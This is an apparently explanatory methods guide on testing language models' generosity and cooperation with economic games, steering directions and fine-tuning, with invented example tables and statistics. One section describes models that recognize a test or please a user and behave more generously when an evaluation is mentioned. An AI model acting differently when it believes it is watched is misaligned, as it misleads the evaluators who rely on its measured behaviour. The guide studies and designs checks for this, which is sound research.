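When games correlate with each other at *r* = 0.22, a battery of four has a reliability of 0.53 and a battery of ten has a reliability of 0.74. This gain in reliability is the main reason to use a battery instead of a single game, but it occurs only when the games correlate. Adding punishment games would mostly mix in a different disposition.

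### What a correlation means for a model

A tester can't simply repeat these studies on one model, since a correlation needs a group of cases that differ. The choice of cases determines what the result means.

| What differs between the cases | What a correlation between two games would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model | Some models are more prosocial than others in both games |
| The persona given to one model | The model can play a character consistently |
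| The wording used in both games | The same cues influence both choices |
| The amount of training on one game | The effect of the training spreads to the other game |

The last row is the closest to a trait-level shift. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that steering with a direction derived from the dictator game also shifted choices in other games.

Differences between models are easier to study but hard to interpret. Across the ten models from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* tabulated in the section on public goods, the share a model gave as dictator correlated at 0.56 with how often it contributed to the pot. Contributing to the pot correlated at 0.96 with cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

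These figures are much higher than those for people, but the ten models are five pairs, and reasoning lowered giving in every pair. Among the five models that didn't reason, the correlation between giving and contributing is about −0.4. This could easily be due to chance, because there are so few models and four of them gave almost exactly half. The format may also have inflated the 0.96, because both games offered an all-or-nothing choice and always listed cooperation first.

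The two kinds of punishment were less closely linked in some models than in people. GPT-4o punished a partner who had treated it selfishly in 13 of 100 trials, but punished as an uninvolved observer in 98. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games. The tester therefore can't assume that measures linked in people will also be linked in a model.

### Comparing a questionnaire with a game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models' stated preferences predicted their play in the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player either passes or takes three-quarters of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. If both players pass on all six turns, they either get nothing or split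 the pot equally, depending on the version.

By backward induction, a selfish player takes on the first turn in both versions, because the player with the last turn always earns more by taking. But people were more willing to keep passing when the game could end in an equal split. Most of the models behaved similarly with either ending. GPT-5.1 was the clearest exception. It always passed when the ending was an equal split, but became likely to take in the second half of the game when the ending was zero.

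The other models may still have had a consistent disposition. A selfish player would take at every turn in either version, so a model that does the same may be consistently selfish even though its play doesn't change with the ending. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, which nearly always took, also passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time. Gemma 4 31B played similarly but didn't have this problem, so selfish calculation is a better explanation for its play than for theirs.

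Saponara and colleagues measured the models' preferences with a standard test of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. It consists of six choices among nine ways of dividing points, and the score is an angle:

arctan((average for the other − 50)/(average for oneself − 50))

Someone who averages 85 points for each player scores 45°, which counts as prosocial. Someone who averages 100 for themselves and 50 for the other player scores 0°, which counts as individualistic.

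People with higher scores tend to cooperate more in the centipede game, but Saponara and colleagues found no such relationship on average in the models. With eight models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would be distinguishable from chance, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

The scores were also unstable. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered them on average, even though the options were the same. GPT-5.4's score changed from selfish to prosocial when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The order effect is stronger evidence of instability, because predicting someone else's choice is a different question, which a person might also answer differently.

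The models behaved more consistently when they were given a persona. Saponara and colleagues gave each model the answers of real participants, along with a label such as "prosocial", and told it to act accordingly. More prosocial profiles generally made the models less likely to take. A model can therefore connect questionnaire answers to behaviour in a game without having a stable preference of its own, so a correlation across personas is weak evidence about the model's default behaviour.

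### Looking for the same disposition in agent tasks

Most users mainly care whether a model that is generous in games also behaves well when it does real work. Cassel and colleagues came closest to measuring this with their tests of whether models help other models, described in the section on need. Their results give some reason for doubt, because they were inconsistent even across these work-like tasks. Grok 4.3 led in one and came close to zero in another.

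A tester could run the battery on the same five models and check whether the games and the tasks rank them alike. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly or differ by one swap of neighbours about 4% of the time. Five models are enough to detect a very close relationship but not a moderate one. The tasks must also give models a chance to give something up for others. Otherwise, a low correlation would show only that the tasks measure something else, such as competence.

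### Models that already know the games

The dictator game and related games appear in textbooks and thousands of papers, many of which were probably in a model's training data. The model may therefore repeat a published result or a textbook solution. People who have studied economics may do the same, but few know the whole literature.

It is hard to tell when this has happened. Phi 4's appeal to the offers that people commonly accept, mentioned in the section on the plain game, may come from a finding about the ultimatum game in its training data. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado hid from the models that their public goods game would repeat, because the training data might have included the finding that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

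Changing the names of the players or the story is a weak check, since a capable model may still recognize the structure. A better check keeps the familiar wording but changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. In the centipede game, the player who takes on the last turn gets 180 points. Suppose passing on that turn now gives each player 200. The last player should pass, so the other player should pass on the turn before to earn 200 instead of 150, and the same reasoning applies back to the first turn. A model that still takes immediately is probably repeating the standard solution or has misunderstood the payoffs.

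The dictator game with a multiplier of four, described in the section on the plain game, works similarly. A model that aims for equal outcomes should give 20 points, while one that has only learned that fair dictators give half may still give 50.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might be generous because it recognizes a test of generosity, and game prompts often make the test easy to recognize. Even Saponara and colleagues' "blinded" prompt, which doesn't reveal the study's purpose, tells the model that it is a participant in a behavioural experiment. The models' play in the centipede game changed little when the prompt instead asked for a prediction about a participant. But both prompts mention an experiment, so the result doesn't show how the models would act outside one.

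Cassel and colleagues found that models' prosocial behaviour changed when the user said the purpose of the work was AI welfare research. The models may have been trying to please the user rather than to pass a test, but in either case their behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

To check for this, the tester can present the same choice in two settings. In one, the model divides 100 points in a game. In the other, it is working through a list of 100 documents and can give some of its computing time to another agent that hasn't finished its job. In half of the prompts in each setting, the tester also tells the model that the conversation is part of an evaluation.

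| | No mention of an evaluation | Evaluation mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 45 | 46 |
| Work task | 20 | 40 |

In this invented example, mentioning the evaluation hardly changes the gift in the game, probably because the model already treats the game as a test. In the work task, the mention doubles the gift from 20 to 40, so 20 is the better estimate of what the model gives in ordinary use. If the model gave 20 in the work task with or without the mention, the lower gift would more likely come from the setting, for instance because the model puts its assigned work first.

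This check can miss a model that recognizes every version as a test. The tester can ask the model in separate conversations what each prompt is for, and see whether it gives less in the versions it takes for ordinary work. The model's answer doesn't prove what influenced its choice, but a prompt it readily identifies as a dictator game is unlikely to reveal how it behaves outside tests.

### Choices without real stakes

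A model in these games gives up nothing it could have used later, so its choice may show only what it treats as appropriate to write.

Böckler and colleagues found that people's hypothetical divisions of money correlated with their real gifts and real help in the maze, but not with their answers to questionnaires about character. Asking a model to divide points is therefore likely to be more informative than asking whether it is generous. But people answering a hypothetical question know from experience what it is like to give up money, and we can't infer from these results what an imaginary loss means to a model.

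A tester can give the model's choice a real consequence by using a resource the model needs for a task. Suppose the model has 100 tool calls (requests to outside software) and needs one for each of 100 documents. If it gives 20 calls to another agent, the software removes them, and the model can process only 80 documents. The tester compares this with a version in which the model is told that the calls are imaginary and that it will keep all 100. If the model gives away 40 calls in the imaginary version but only 10 when the loss is real, the imaginary version overstated its willingness to give.

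The remaining problem is that giving up calls leaves the user's documents unfinished, so a model that keeps its calls may be loyal to the user rather than selfish. Telling the model that the user is happy with any division removes part of this ambiguity, but it also makes the sacrifice smaller, since nobody then minds if the work remains unfinished. A tester can give the model's choice real consequences, but may be unable to make them matter to the model the way money matters to a person.

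### Whether to call it altruism

Zhang and colleagues call a model's gifts altruistic, following the usual practice in economics, where the word refers only to choices and their consequences. Biologists go further and call the behaviour of insects and even bacteria altruistic when it helps others but harms the organism itself, without supposing that bacteria care about others. In either sense, a model doesn't need feelings or intentions to behave altruistically.

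Using the word for both people and models also makes findings easier to compare. If researchers used different terms for people and models that made identical choices, they would be assuming that the two differ.

Psychologists usually reserve "altruism" for acts whose ultimate aim is another's welfare. By this standard, even people who give in the dictator game may not qualify, since some give only to appear fair to others or to themselves. Saponara and colleagues state that language models are neither sentient nor intentional, and they interpret the models' unstable scores as responses to a particular task rather than as social preferences like people's. If they are right, a model can't have the aim that this definition requires.

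The experiment supports the claim about instability better than the claim about sentience. If a person's answers depended on the order of the options, we would conclude that their preferences were poorly measured, not that they had no aims. Perfectly consistent gifts wouldn't prove concern for the recipient either, because a simple program could produce them.

When Zhang and colleagues changed internal features linked to strategies such as splitting equally or giving nothing, the model's gifts changed substantially. Changing features linked to positive or negative sentiment had little effect. The labels came from the words that each feature made more likely, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these labels don't establish human-like processes. Still, these results fit a model that selects a rule for dividing money at least as well as one that responds to sympathy.

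The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it affects what readers expect of a model. Someone who reads that training made a model "more altruistic" may assume it will look after people in situations the researchers never tested. "Gave more in the dictator game and contributed more to the pot" is longer but is limited to what the tester observed. A researcher who uses "altruistic" should say that the word describes choices, and name the games in which the model made them.

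## Comparing a model before and after a change

To find out whether training or steering has made a model more prosocial, a tester runs the same set of games on the original and changed models and compares their scores in each game. A higher score in one game can have several causes, so the tester should predict before testing what pattern of scores each cause would produce across the games.

### Fixing the design in advance

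Running another version of a prompt takes seconds and costs very little, so it is easy to keep adjusting an experiment until it gives the expected answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such adjustments can change the result. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules to test whether a number mentioned in the prompt pulls a model's estimates towards it. Some combinations showed a strong effect like the one in people, some showed none, and some showed the opposite.

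Vaccaro recommends publishing a plan before collecting data. The plan should include the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the rules for discarding answers, the statistical tests, and the number of prompts the researchers tried while developing the experiment.

When the comparison uses a battery of games, the plan should also list which games and wordings resemble the training data, because only results from the rest can be evidence of a trait-level shift.

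An analysis plan offers little protection if the tester has already seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who reword the instructions, change the output format and adjust the settings until a result becomes statistically significant. They could do all this before writing the plan, so the paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't available yet. A tester comparing two versions of a model can do much the same by choosing the wordings using the original model before the changed one exists.

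### Running both versions

The tester should give both versions the same prompts, sums, answer format and reasoning setting. The sums matter even when the incentives stay the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing only the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated. If a company hosts the model, the tester should also alternate between the versions, because providers sometimes update a hosted model without renaming it.

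Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce the number of samples needed, unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Suppose a model gives 50 points with a probability of 45% and nothing otherwise, and training raises the probability to 55%. The average gift rises from 22.5 to 27.5 points. At a temperature of zero, where the model always gives its most likely answer, the gift would jump from 0 to 50. A much larger rise in the probability, from 55% to 95%, wouldn't change the gift at temperature zero.

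Comparing a changed model with the original is not always enough, because further training can change a model's choices whatever the training data contain. In the trust game used by Kumar and colleagues, even copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent more to strangers than the original model did. Copies trained on friendly documents sent more still, so the hostile content reduced trust relative to similar training with friendlier content. Someone who compared only the original and the copies trained on hostile documents might conclude instead that reading about exploitation makes a model more trusting.

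The tester should therefore also train a control copy for the same time on similar text without the social content. For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same strength. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used this kind of control when adding a direction that made a model give harmful answers. Harmful answers became more common as the strength increased, but a random direction of equal size had no such effect.

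### Comprehension checks and placebo tasks

A change can also make a model worse at understanding the game, so the tester should ask both versions the same questions about the rules, in conversations separate from the games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models on the payoffs, anonymity, the kinds of reputation and how players would meet, and every model answered every question correctly. If the original model answers 95% correctly and the changed one only 70%, a difference in how much they give may come from confusion about the rules.

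Testers can also safely use comprehension scores to choose wordings, because the scores don't reveal how much the model gives. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) revised its prompt until Llama 2, an early Meta model, understood it well, and the final prompt also worked for two other models. However, the tester shouldn't drop a wording just because the changed model fails the questions about it. The comparison would then use easier prompts than planned and leave out the cases where the change did the most damage.

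Zhang and colleagues used three short puzzles as placebo tasks. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1. The answers to the other two are 5 minutes and 7 days. The results are in the next section.

These puzzles are a fairly weak test because they have correct answers. A model that reliably answers that the ball costs $1 may keep doing so even if the change makes it give larger numbers when several answers are acceptable. A better test would also include placebo tasks without a correct answer, such as dividing 100 minutes between two household chores or guessing the weight of a parcel.

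Another check is to have half of the dictator prompts ask how much the model keeps instead of how much it gives. A more generous model should name a smaller number in these prompts, while a model that just tends to name larger numbers will keep more.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how four possible changes would affect a model that starts by giving less than half, assuming that the public goods and punishment games are anonymous and have one round.

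| Game or check | More concern for others | Stronger equal-split rule | More concern for reputation or return | Habit of naming larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Rises | Moves towards 50 | Same | Rises |
| Needy recipient | Rises, perhaps more than in the plain game | Moves towards 50, so the need effect shrinks | Same | Rises |
| Repeated, alternating roles | Rises | Moves towards 50 | Rises | Rises |
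| Observed | Rises, unless already near half | Moves towards 50 | Rises | Rises |
| Public good | Rises | Moves towards 50, or towards what the model expects from others | Same | Rises |
| Punishment | Could go either way | May rise after unequal splits | Same | Rises, even after an equal split |
| Placebo tasks | Same | Same, unless the task is to divide something | Same | Rises |
| Plain game, asking for the amount kept | Falls | Moves towards 50 | Same | Rises |

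Greater concern for others, a stronger equal-split rule and a habit of naming larger numbers all raise the gift, so the plain game alone can't distinguish between them. It can only provide evidence against greater concern for reputation or for getting something in return.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model in different ways. The scores below are invented. They are in points out of 100, with the change from the original model in brackets. In the observed game, later partners learn what the model gave, so it can benefit from a good reputation.

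| | Before | Model A after | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 42 (+12) | 30 (0) |
| Needy recipient | 40 | 51 (+11) | 40 (0) |
| Repeated, alternating roles | 38 | 49 (+11) | 49 (+11) |
| Observed | 45 | 50 (+5) | 58 (+13) |
| Public good | 40 | 55 (+15) | 41 (+1) |
| Punishment | 20 | 21 (+1) | 20 (0) |
| Need effect | 10 | 9 (−1) | 10 (0) |
| Repetition effect | 8 | 7 (−1) | 19 (+11) |
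| Reputation effect | 15 | 8 (−7) | 28 (+13) |

Model A's results fit a general rise in concern for others. It gives more in every game except punishment, including the plain and needy-recipient games, where it gains nothing by being generous. Its punishment score barely changes, which is some evidence against a habit of naming larger numbers, though the placebo tasks would be a better test.

A stronger equal-split rule fits A's results less well. In the plain game, A's giving rises from 30 to 42, which is 60% of the way to an equal split of 50. If a stronger rule closed 60% of the gap in every game, A would give 46 to the needy recipient (it actually gives 51), about 45 in the repeated game (actually 49) and 48 in the observed game (actually 50), and would contribute 46 to the pot (actually 55). The need effect would also fall from 10 to 4, but it falls only to 9.

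Model B's behavior fits a greater concern for reputation or repayment. It gives more only when a partner can repay it or when later partners will learn what it did. Its private gifts don't change, even to someone in need, and its contribution to the pot hardly changes. B may have come to value future earnings more, or to expect that others will treat it better if it is generous. A tester could check whether B's extra giving disappears in a round that it knows is the last.

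The three effects show B's change clearly but would barely show A's, because a general rise adds similar amounts to the plain gift and to the gifts in the other versions, and subtraction removes most of it. This is another reason to report the gifts themselves alongside the effects.

A's reputation effect may be smaller because of the ceiling at an equal split. Its private gift rose by 12 points, but its observed gift was already 45 and had little room to rise. If so, A may be as sensitive to being observed as it was before the change.

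However, B gave 58 in the observed game, so the game allows gifts above half. The ceiling explanation works only if A tends not to give more than an equal split. The tester can check this by repeating the plain and observed games with the recipient getting half a point for each point given. An equal outcome then requires a gift of about 67, which leaves A room to give more when observed. If A's reputation effect is still smaller than the original model's in these games, A probably responds less to being observed.

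### Why wordings count, not answers

The example is convincing only if the changes are larger than chance would produce, which is easy to misjudge. Suppose the tester uses 20 wordings of the plain game and collects 50 answers to each from both versions, and single answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. If all 1,000 answers from one version were independent, the standard error of their average would be 15/√1000, or 0.47 points, and the standard error of the difference between the versions would be about 0.67 points.

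Training may raise the gift by 20 points under one wording and lower it by 2 under another. If the change has a standard deviation of 8 points across 20 wordings, the standard error of the average change is 8/√20, or about 1.8 points. A standard error that leaves out the variation between wordings is smaller, but it describes only how much the result would vary if the tester used the same 20 wordings again. A claim about how the model behaves in general must also hold for wordings the tester didn't try.

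Psychologists have known this problem since the 1970s as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies it to language models. In the original thought experiment, one researcher wants to show that people perform a task better with nouns than with verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. Each picks a small set of nouns and verbs at random and tests them thoroughly. Both could find statistically significant support, because each result is reliable only for the words tested.

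*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured how much Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users. Its statistical tests treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent, but responses to the same prompt resembled each other, so together they carried only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. As a result, the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations remained significant in a test that compared the generations prompt by prompt.

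The same approach works for a battery of 20 wordings. The tester averages each model's 50 answers to each wording, subtracts the original model's average from the changed model's, and treats the 20 differences as the data. Miller recommends this paired comparison, which has the same advantage here as for the need effect. Nadaf also treats each prompt as one observation, however many answers it produced.

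A simple test is to flip the signs of the 20 differences at random many times, computing the average each time. If training had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped averages should often be as large as the real one. If they almost never are, chance is an unlikely explanation.

More answers per wording would help very little. The variance of the change per wording is 8², or 64, and random variation between answers contributes at most 2 × 15²/50, or 9, of that. Even with unlimited answers, the standard error would fall only from 1.8 to about 1.7. Doubling the number of wordings would reduce it to about 1.3.

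Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, it simplifies to

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

where *n* is the number of wordings, *s* is the standard deviation of the change per wording, and *d* is the smallest change the tester wants to detect. With *s* at 8 points, the tester needs about 20 wordings to detect a change of 5 points and about 56 to detect a change of 3. The wordings must also differ in substance, because 20 prompts that vary only in punctuation would count as little more than one.

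These calculations apply to one trained model. Supporting a claim about the training method requires several training runs, since another run on the same data might produce a different model. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues trained three copies on each set of documents. Three runs are enough to reveal large differences between copies, but not to estimate the method's average effect precisely.

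### Testing several games

The more tests a battery contains, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. If the tester runs six independent tests and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The risk is usually lower when the tests share data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which six comparisons among four equally good models produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

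Holm's method keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. The tester ranks the six *p*-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. The tester stops at the first that fails and treats it and all larger *p*-values as not significant.

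Suppose the change per wording has a standard deviation of 8 points in every game. A's changes in the plain, needy-recipient, repeated and public goods games pass easily. Its rise of 5 points in the observed game has a *p*-value of about 0.012, which passes because the fifth limit is 0.05/2, or 0.025. Under Bonferroni's simpler correction, the limit for every *p*-value is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so this result would fail. The tester should therefore name the correction method in the plan.

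The correction must cover every comparison the tester made, not only those that seem worth reporting. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this by running and correcting all the comparisons together. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models in pairs, correction reduced the number of significant differences from five of 15 to three.

The change in the reputation effect needs its own test because it combines the changes in two games. If those changes are independent, its standard error is about 2.5 points. A's reputation effect fell by 7 points, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the 1-point falls in its need and repetition effects could easily be chance.

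The case for B depends on some scores staying the same, which a non-significant difference doesn't show. The tester should decide in advance the largest change that would be unimportant, such as 5 points, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin. Bin Tareaf used this method to test whether models match people.

With 20 wordings and a standard error of 1.8, the interval extends about 3 points on either side. B's unchanged plain gift passes the check, but a 3-point rise in a placebo task measured with the same precision would fail, because the interval would reach 6. This check is stricter than asking whether the placebo rise is significant, since a small experiment could pass that test because it measures imprecisely.

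### Looking at the whole distribution

An average can rise by the same amount for different reasons. A's plain gift would rise from 30 to 42 if every answer grew by 12 points, if 24% of answers switched from nothing to an equal split, or if 12% switched from nothing to the whole endowment. In the last case, most answers would be unchanged, and the tester should read the answers that gave everything away to see whether the model had misunderstood the question.

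An unchanged average can also hide a large change. The original model might give exactly 30 every time, while B gives 50 in 60% of its answers and 0 in the other 40%. Both average 30, but B is much less predictable. The Wasserstein distance, which Bin Tareaf uses to compare models' choices with people's in one game, would detect this. It measures how far answers have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 60% of answers move by 20 points and 40% by 30, so the distance is 24 points.

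Ordinary box plots work poorly for dictator games because so many answers are exactly 50. If the middle half of the answers are identical, the box shrinks to a line and the plot may show up to half of the answers as outliers. *Benevolent Dictators?* uses a more detailed kind of plot for this reason. A table showing how often each version gives nothing, less than half, exactly half and more than half is simpler and usually enough. The table also helps in checking for a possible ceiling in A's answers, since many observed gifts of exactly 50 would support that explanation.

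### Why one prosociality score hides the difference

Averaging the six games into one score would hide that B is no more generous than the original model when generosity can't benefit it. The original model would score 35.5, A 44.7 and B 39.7, so B would look like a milder version of A, with a little under half of its improvement.

The ranking of the two models would also depend on which games the tester included. If the battery had five observed games instead of one, all with the same results, A's average would rise by 7.5 points and B's by 7.7. B would then seem to have improved more, even though neither model had behaved differently.

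The tester needs to see how the results differ between games, and averaging them would hide this. Averaging would be useful for reducing random error if all the games measured the same thing.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* groups cooperation games separately from punishment games, which avoids mixing punishment with generosity. But this grouping doesn't distinguish A from B, because both averages rise across the other five games, A's by 10.8 points and B's by 5. It is more useful to separate games where generosity can benefit the model later from games where it can't. In the plain, needy-recipient and public goods games, where it can't, A's average rises by 12.7 points and B's by 0.3. In the repeated and observed games, where it can, A's rises by 8 and B's by 12. These two averages work in a summary, but readers still need the individual scores to tell whether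 a model gives more weight to others' interests or has only become more likely to split everything equally.

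## What happened when researchers changed a model

No published study appears to have run the whole battery on a model before and after a change. Researchers have tested changed models on overlapping parts of it, most often the plain dictator game, and on other games such as the ultimatum and trust games. In most of these experiments, a change made in one setting also affected choices in another. Whether the model became more or less prosocial is less clear, because other explanations often fit the results just as well.

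### Building a direction from generous and selfish prompts

Zhang and colleagues built their direction from the difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activity under two prompts, one with the word "generous" and the other with "selfish". They measured this difference at each prompt's last token, in all 32 of the model's layers.

Some of this difference may come from the two words themselves and have nothing to do with dividing money. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activity down into many features, which often have a recognizable meaning. They measured how strongly the difference pointed along each feature, and repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts. Some pairs used different sums, and others used different words, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that stood out and pointed the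 same way in all nine pairs, then selected the 2,048 strongest.

To check whether these features influence giving, the researchers ran the generous prompt but set some of the features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. The average gift fell most, by 10.3 percentage points, when they changed features that were more active in reasoning tasks, such as maths problems, than in quick judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It fell by 1.0 point when they changed the features more active in quick judgments, and by 0.6 points when they changed a random set of the remaining features.

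The final direction combines 655 features from the reasoning and quick-judgment groups. Each feature is weighted by the difference in its activity between the generous and selfish prompts. The steered model is given a neutral prompt, so a change in its choices comes from the added direction, not from an instruction about character.

### What this direction changed in other games

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same direction to other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its endowment on average without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good, ultimatum offers and gifts in dictator games with multipliers rose and fell in the same way. Answers to the three placebo puzzles hardly changed.

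This steering experiment comes closer than any other so far to showing a trait-level shift. The trust game is especially useful for detecting an increase because the model already gave nearly half in the plain game and had little room to give more. But a player may also send more in the trust game because it expects more back or is more willing to take a risk.

The results for the ultimatum responder suggest that the direction may not represent kindness. Steering towards generosity raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A responder who cares about the proposer has no reason to become more demanding, because refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula, by contrast, predicts that a responder accepts any share of the money of at least

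*α*/(1 + 2*α*)

where *α* is the dislike of having less than the other player. If *α* rises from 0.25 to 1, the lowest acceptable share rises from about 17% to 33%. A stronger dislike of having less could therefore explain the higher demands, and so could a stronger rule that money should be split equally.

The equal-split rule also explains the other results fairly well. Steering moved gifts in the plain game towards half, and the amount sent in the trust game rose to just below half. The features fit this explanation too, since those linked to fairness made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while those linked to self-interest favoured "zero" and "minimal". A tester could check the explanation by giving the steered model a recipient who is 70 points short of what they need. The gift should stay near 50 if steering strengthened an equal-split rule, but rise further if it increased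 concern for the recipient.

### A direction built from moral dilemmas

*Persona Vectors in Games* built its altruism direction from moral dilemmas rather than games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas about situations such as donating to charity or helping a coworker. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the experimenters kept the pairs in which the ratings matched the instructions. They then averaged Qwen's activity over each answer and subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

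The direction came from ordinary dilemmas, so even its effect on the dictator game is evidence that it transfers to a new setting. The model gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. With steering, it also offered more in the ultimatum game, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and paid more compensation to a player who had lost $100 because of the model. An equal-split rule can't explain an average gift above half, so this direction seems to differ from the one Zhang and colleagues found.

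Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but stronger steering raised its offers. Altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single direction, or strong steering may damage the model's reasoning. At the most extreme settings, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The six games didn't include a placebo task, which would have helped to show how much of the change came from this damage.

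### Kinder words without kinder choices

Steering changed the model's writing more reliably than its actions. In the game about compensation, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, but the amount paid rose by only 50%. A tester who relied on the ratings would greatly overestimate the change in behavior.

*Persona Vectors in Games* also tested a forgiveness direction, built in the same way, in situations where another player had behaved badly. Steering with it made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in a trust game after a betrayal, in a game with costly punishment and in one where it chose a partner. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious amount, around $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties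 and point out what both could gain.

The experimenters also built steering directions for how altruistic or forgiving the model predicts others will be. These changed its predictions about other players more than the directions for its own behaviour did. Steering can therefore change a model's predictions about others somewhat separately from its own generosity, which is a reason to collect those predictions from steered models in the trust and public goods games.

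### Steering without a clear effect

*Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) tested a more specific kind of steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt specified the dictator's age and gender, whether it could take money as well as give it, and whether it would meet the recipient afterwards. Without steering, the model calculated the final amounts correctly in only 571 of 1,000 trials. In those 571 trials, the odds of giving anything were about 2.3 times as high when the players would meet later.

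Ma then tried to strengthen or weaken the effect of the dictator's gender, using 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers. Stronger steering should have made female characters give more relative to male ones, and steering the other way should have done the opposite. But steering strength barely correlated with the gender gap. Female characters gave more in 315 of the 320 combinations of strength and layer with a statistically significant gap, even though many of those combinations steered in the opposite direction.

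The method may explain why. Before adding the gender direction, Ma kept only the part of it that pointed along the direction for giving $10 instead of nothing. This step leaves some multiple of the same giving direction, whatever factor a tester starts with. Adding it should therefore affect male and female characters alike, and we can learn little about gender from it. What remained of the gender direction was also very small.

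In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, choices changed steadily with the strength of the intervention. Checking for this pattern across several strengths is better than relying on a significant result at one strength and one layer, which is easy to mistake for success.

### Rewarding a model for exploiting a partner

The effects of training on one game can also carry over to another. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for earning as many points as possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner. The model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly than the original model in the dictator game, and its answers shifted in the same direction on a test of social value orientation and a narcissism questionnaire.

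The dictator game has no partner whose cooperation the model could exploit, so the model must have learned something broader than how to play against one kind of opponent. It may have become less concerned about others in general, or it may have learned to maximize its own points whenever a prompt looks like a game. The narcissism questionnaire has no points to win, so the model's answers to it are some evidence that it became less concerned about others. But people's descriptions of their own character predict their giving poorly, and the same may be true of models.

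A useful control would be to train another copy with the same reward, but against a partner who stops cooperating after a defection. If the game has no fixed end and each round is likely to be followed by another, cooperating would then earn more points than defecting. If this copy also became more selfish in the dictator game, the cause would probably be training the model to maximize its score. If it didn't, a better explanation would be that the first copy had practiced exploiting its partner.

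### Training on documents about users

In the training described in the first section, Kumar and colleagues varied the documents about people that they trained a model on, and didn't reward any choice. They used 12,358 documents for each version, and the friendly and hostile documents covered the same tasks and settings.

Friendly and hostile training both made Qwen3-32B send more money to strangers in the trust game than the original model did. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, only friendly training had this effect. It sent a stranger $2.3 out of $10 before training, $3.4 after friendly training and $1.1 after hostile training. In both models, friendly training led to larger transfers than hostile training.

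Kumar and colleagues also showed the Qwen models ten past exchanges with other players. In some games, a random device determined how much came back, but the rest of the money still went to another participant. The table shows the average amount sent, out of $10.

| Who decided the return | Past returns | Friendly training | Hostile training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
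| A user of AI assistants | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

Hostile training seems to have made the model distrust people, especially the AI users described in the documents. When a device decided the return, the model sent slightly more after generous returns and clearly more after exploitative ones. If the training had simply made the model less willing to part with money, it should have sent less in this case too. Calling the model less altruistic based on the trust game alone would therefore be misleading.

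The evidence on devices is weaker for OLMo. Its hostile version also sent more to a device than to a person with the same exploitative record ($3.5 compared with $1.5). But its friendly version sent the device $6.5, so hostile training was still associated with lower transfers to the device.

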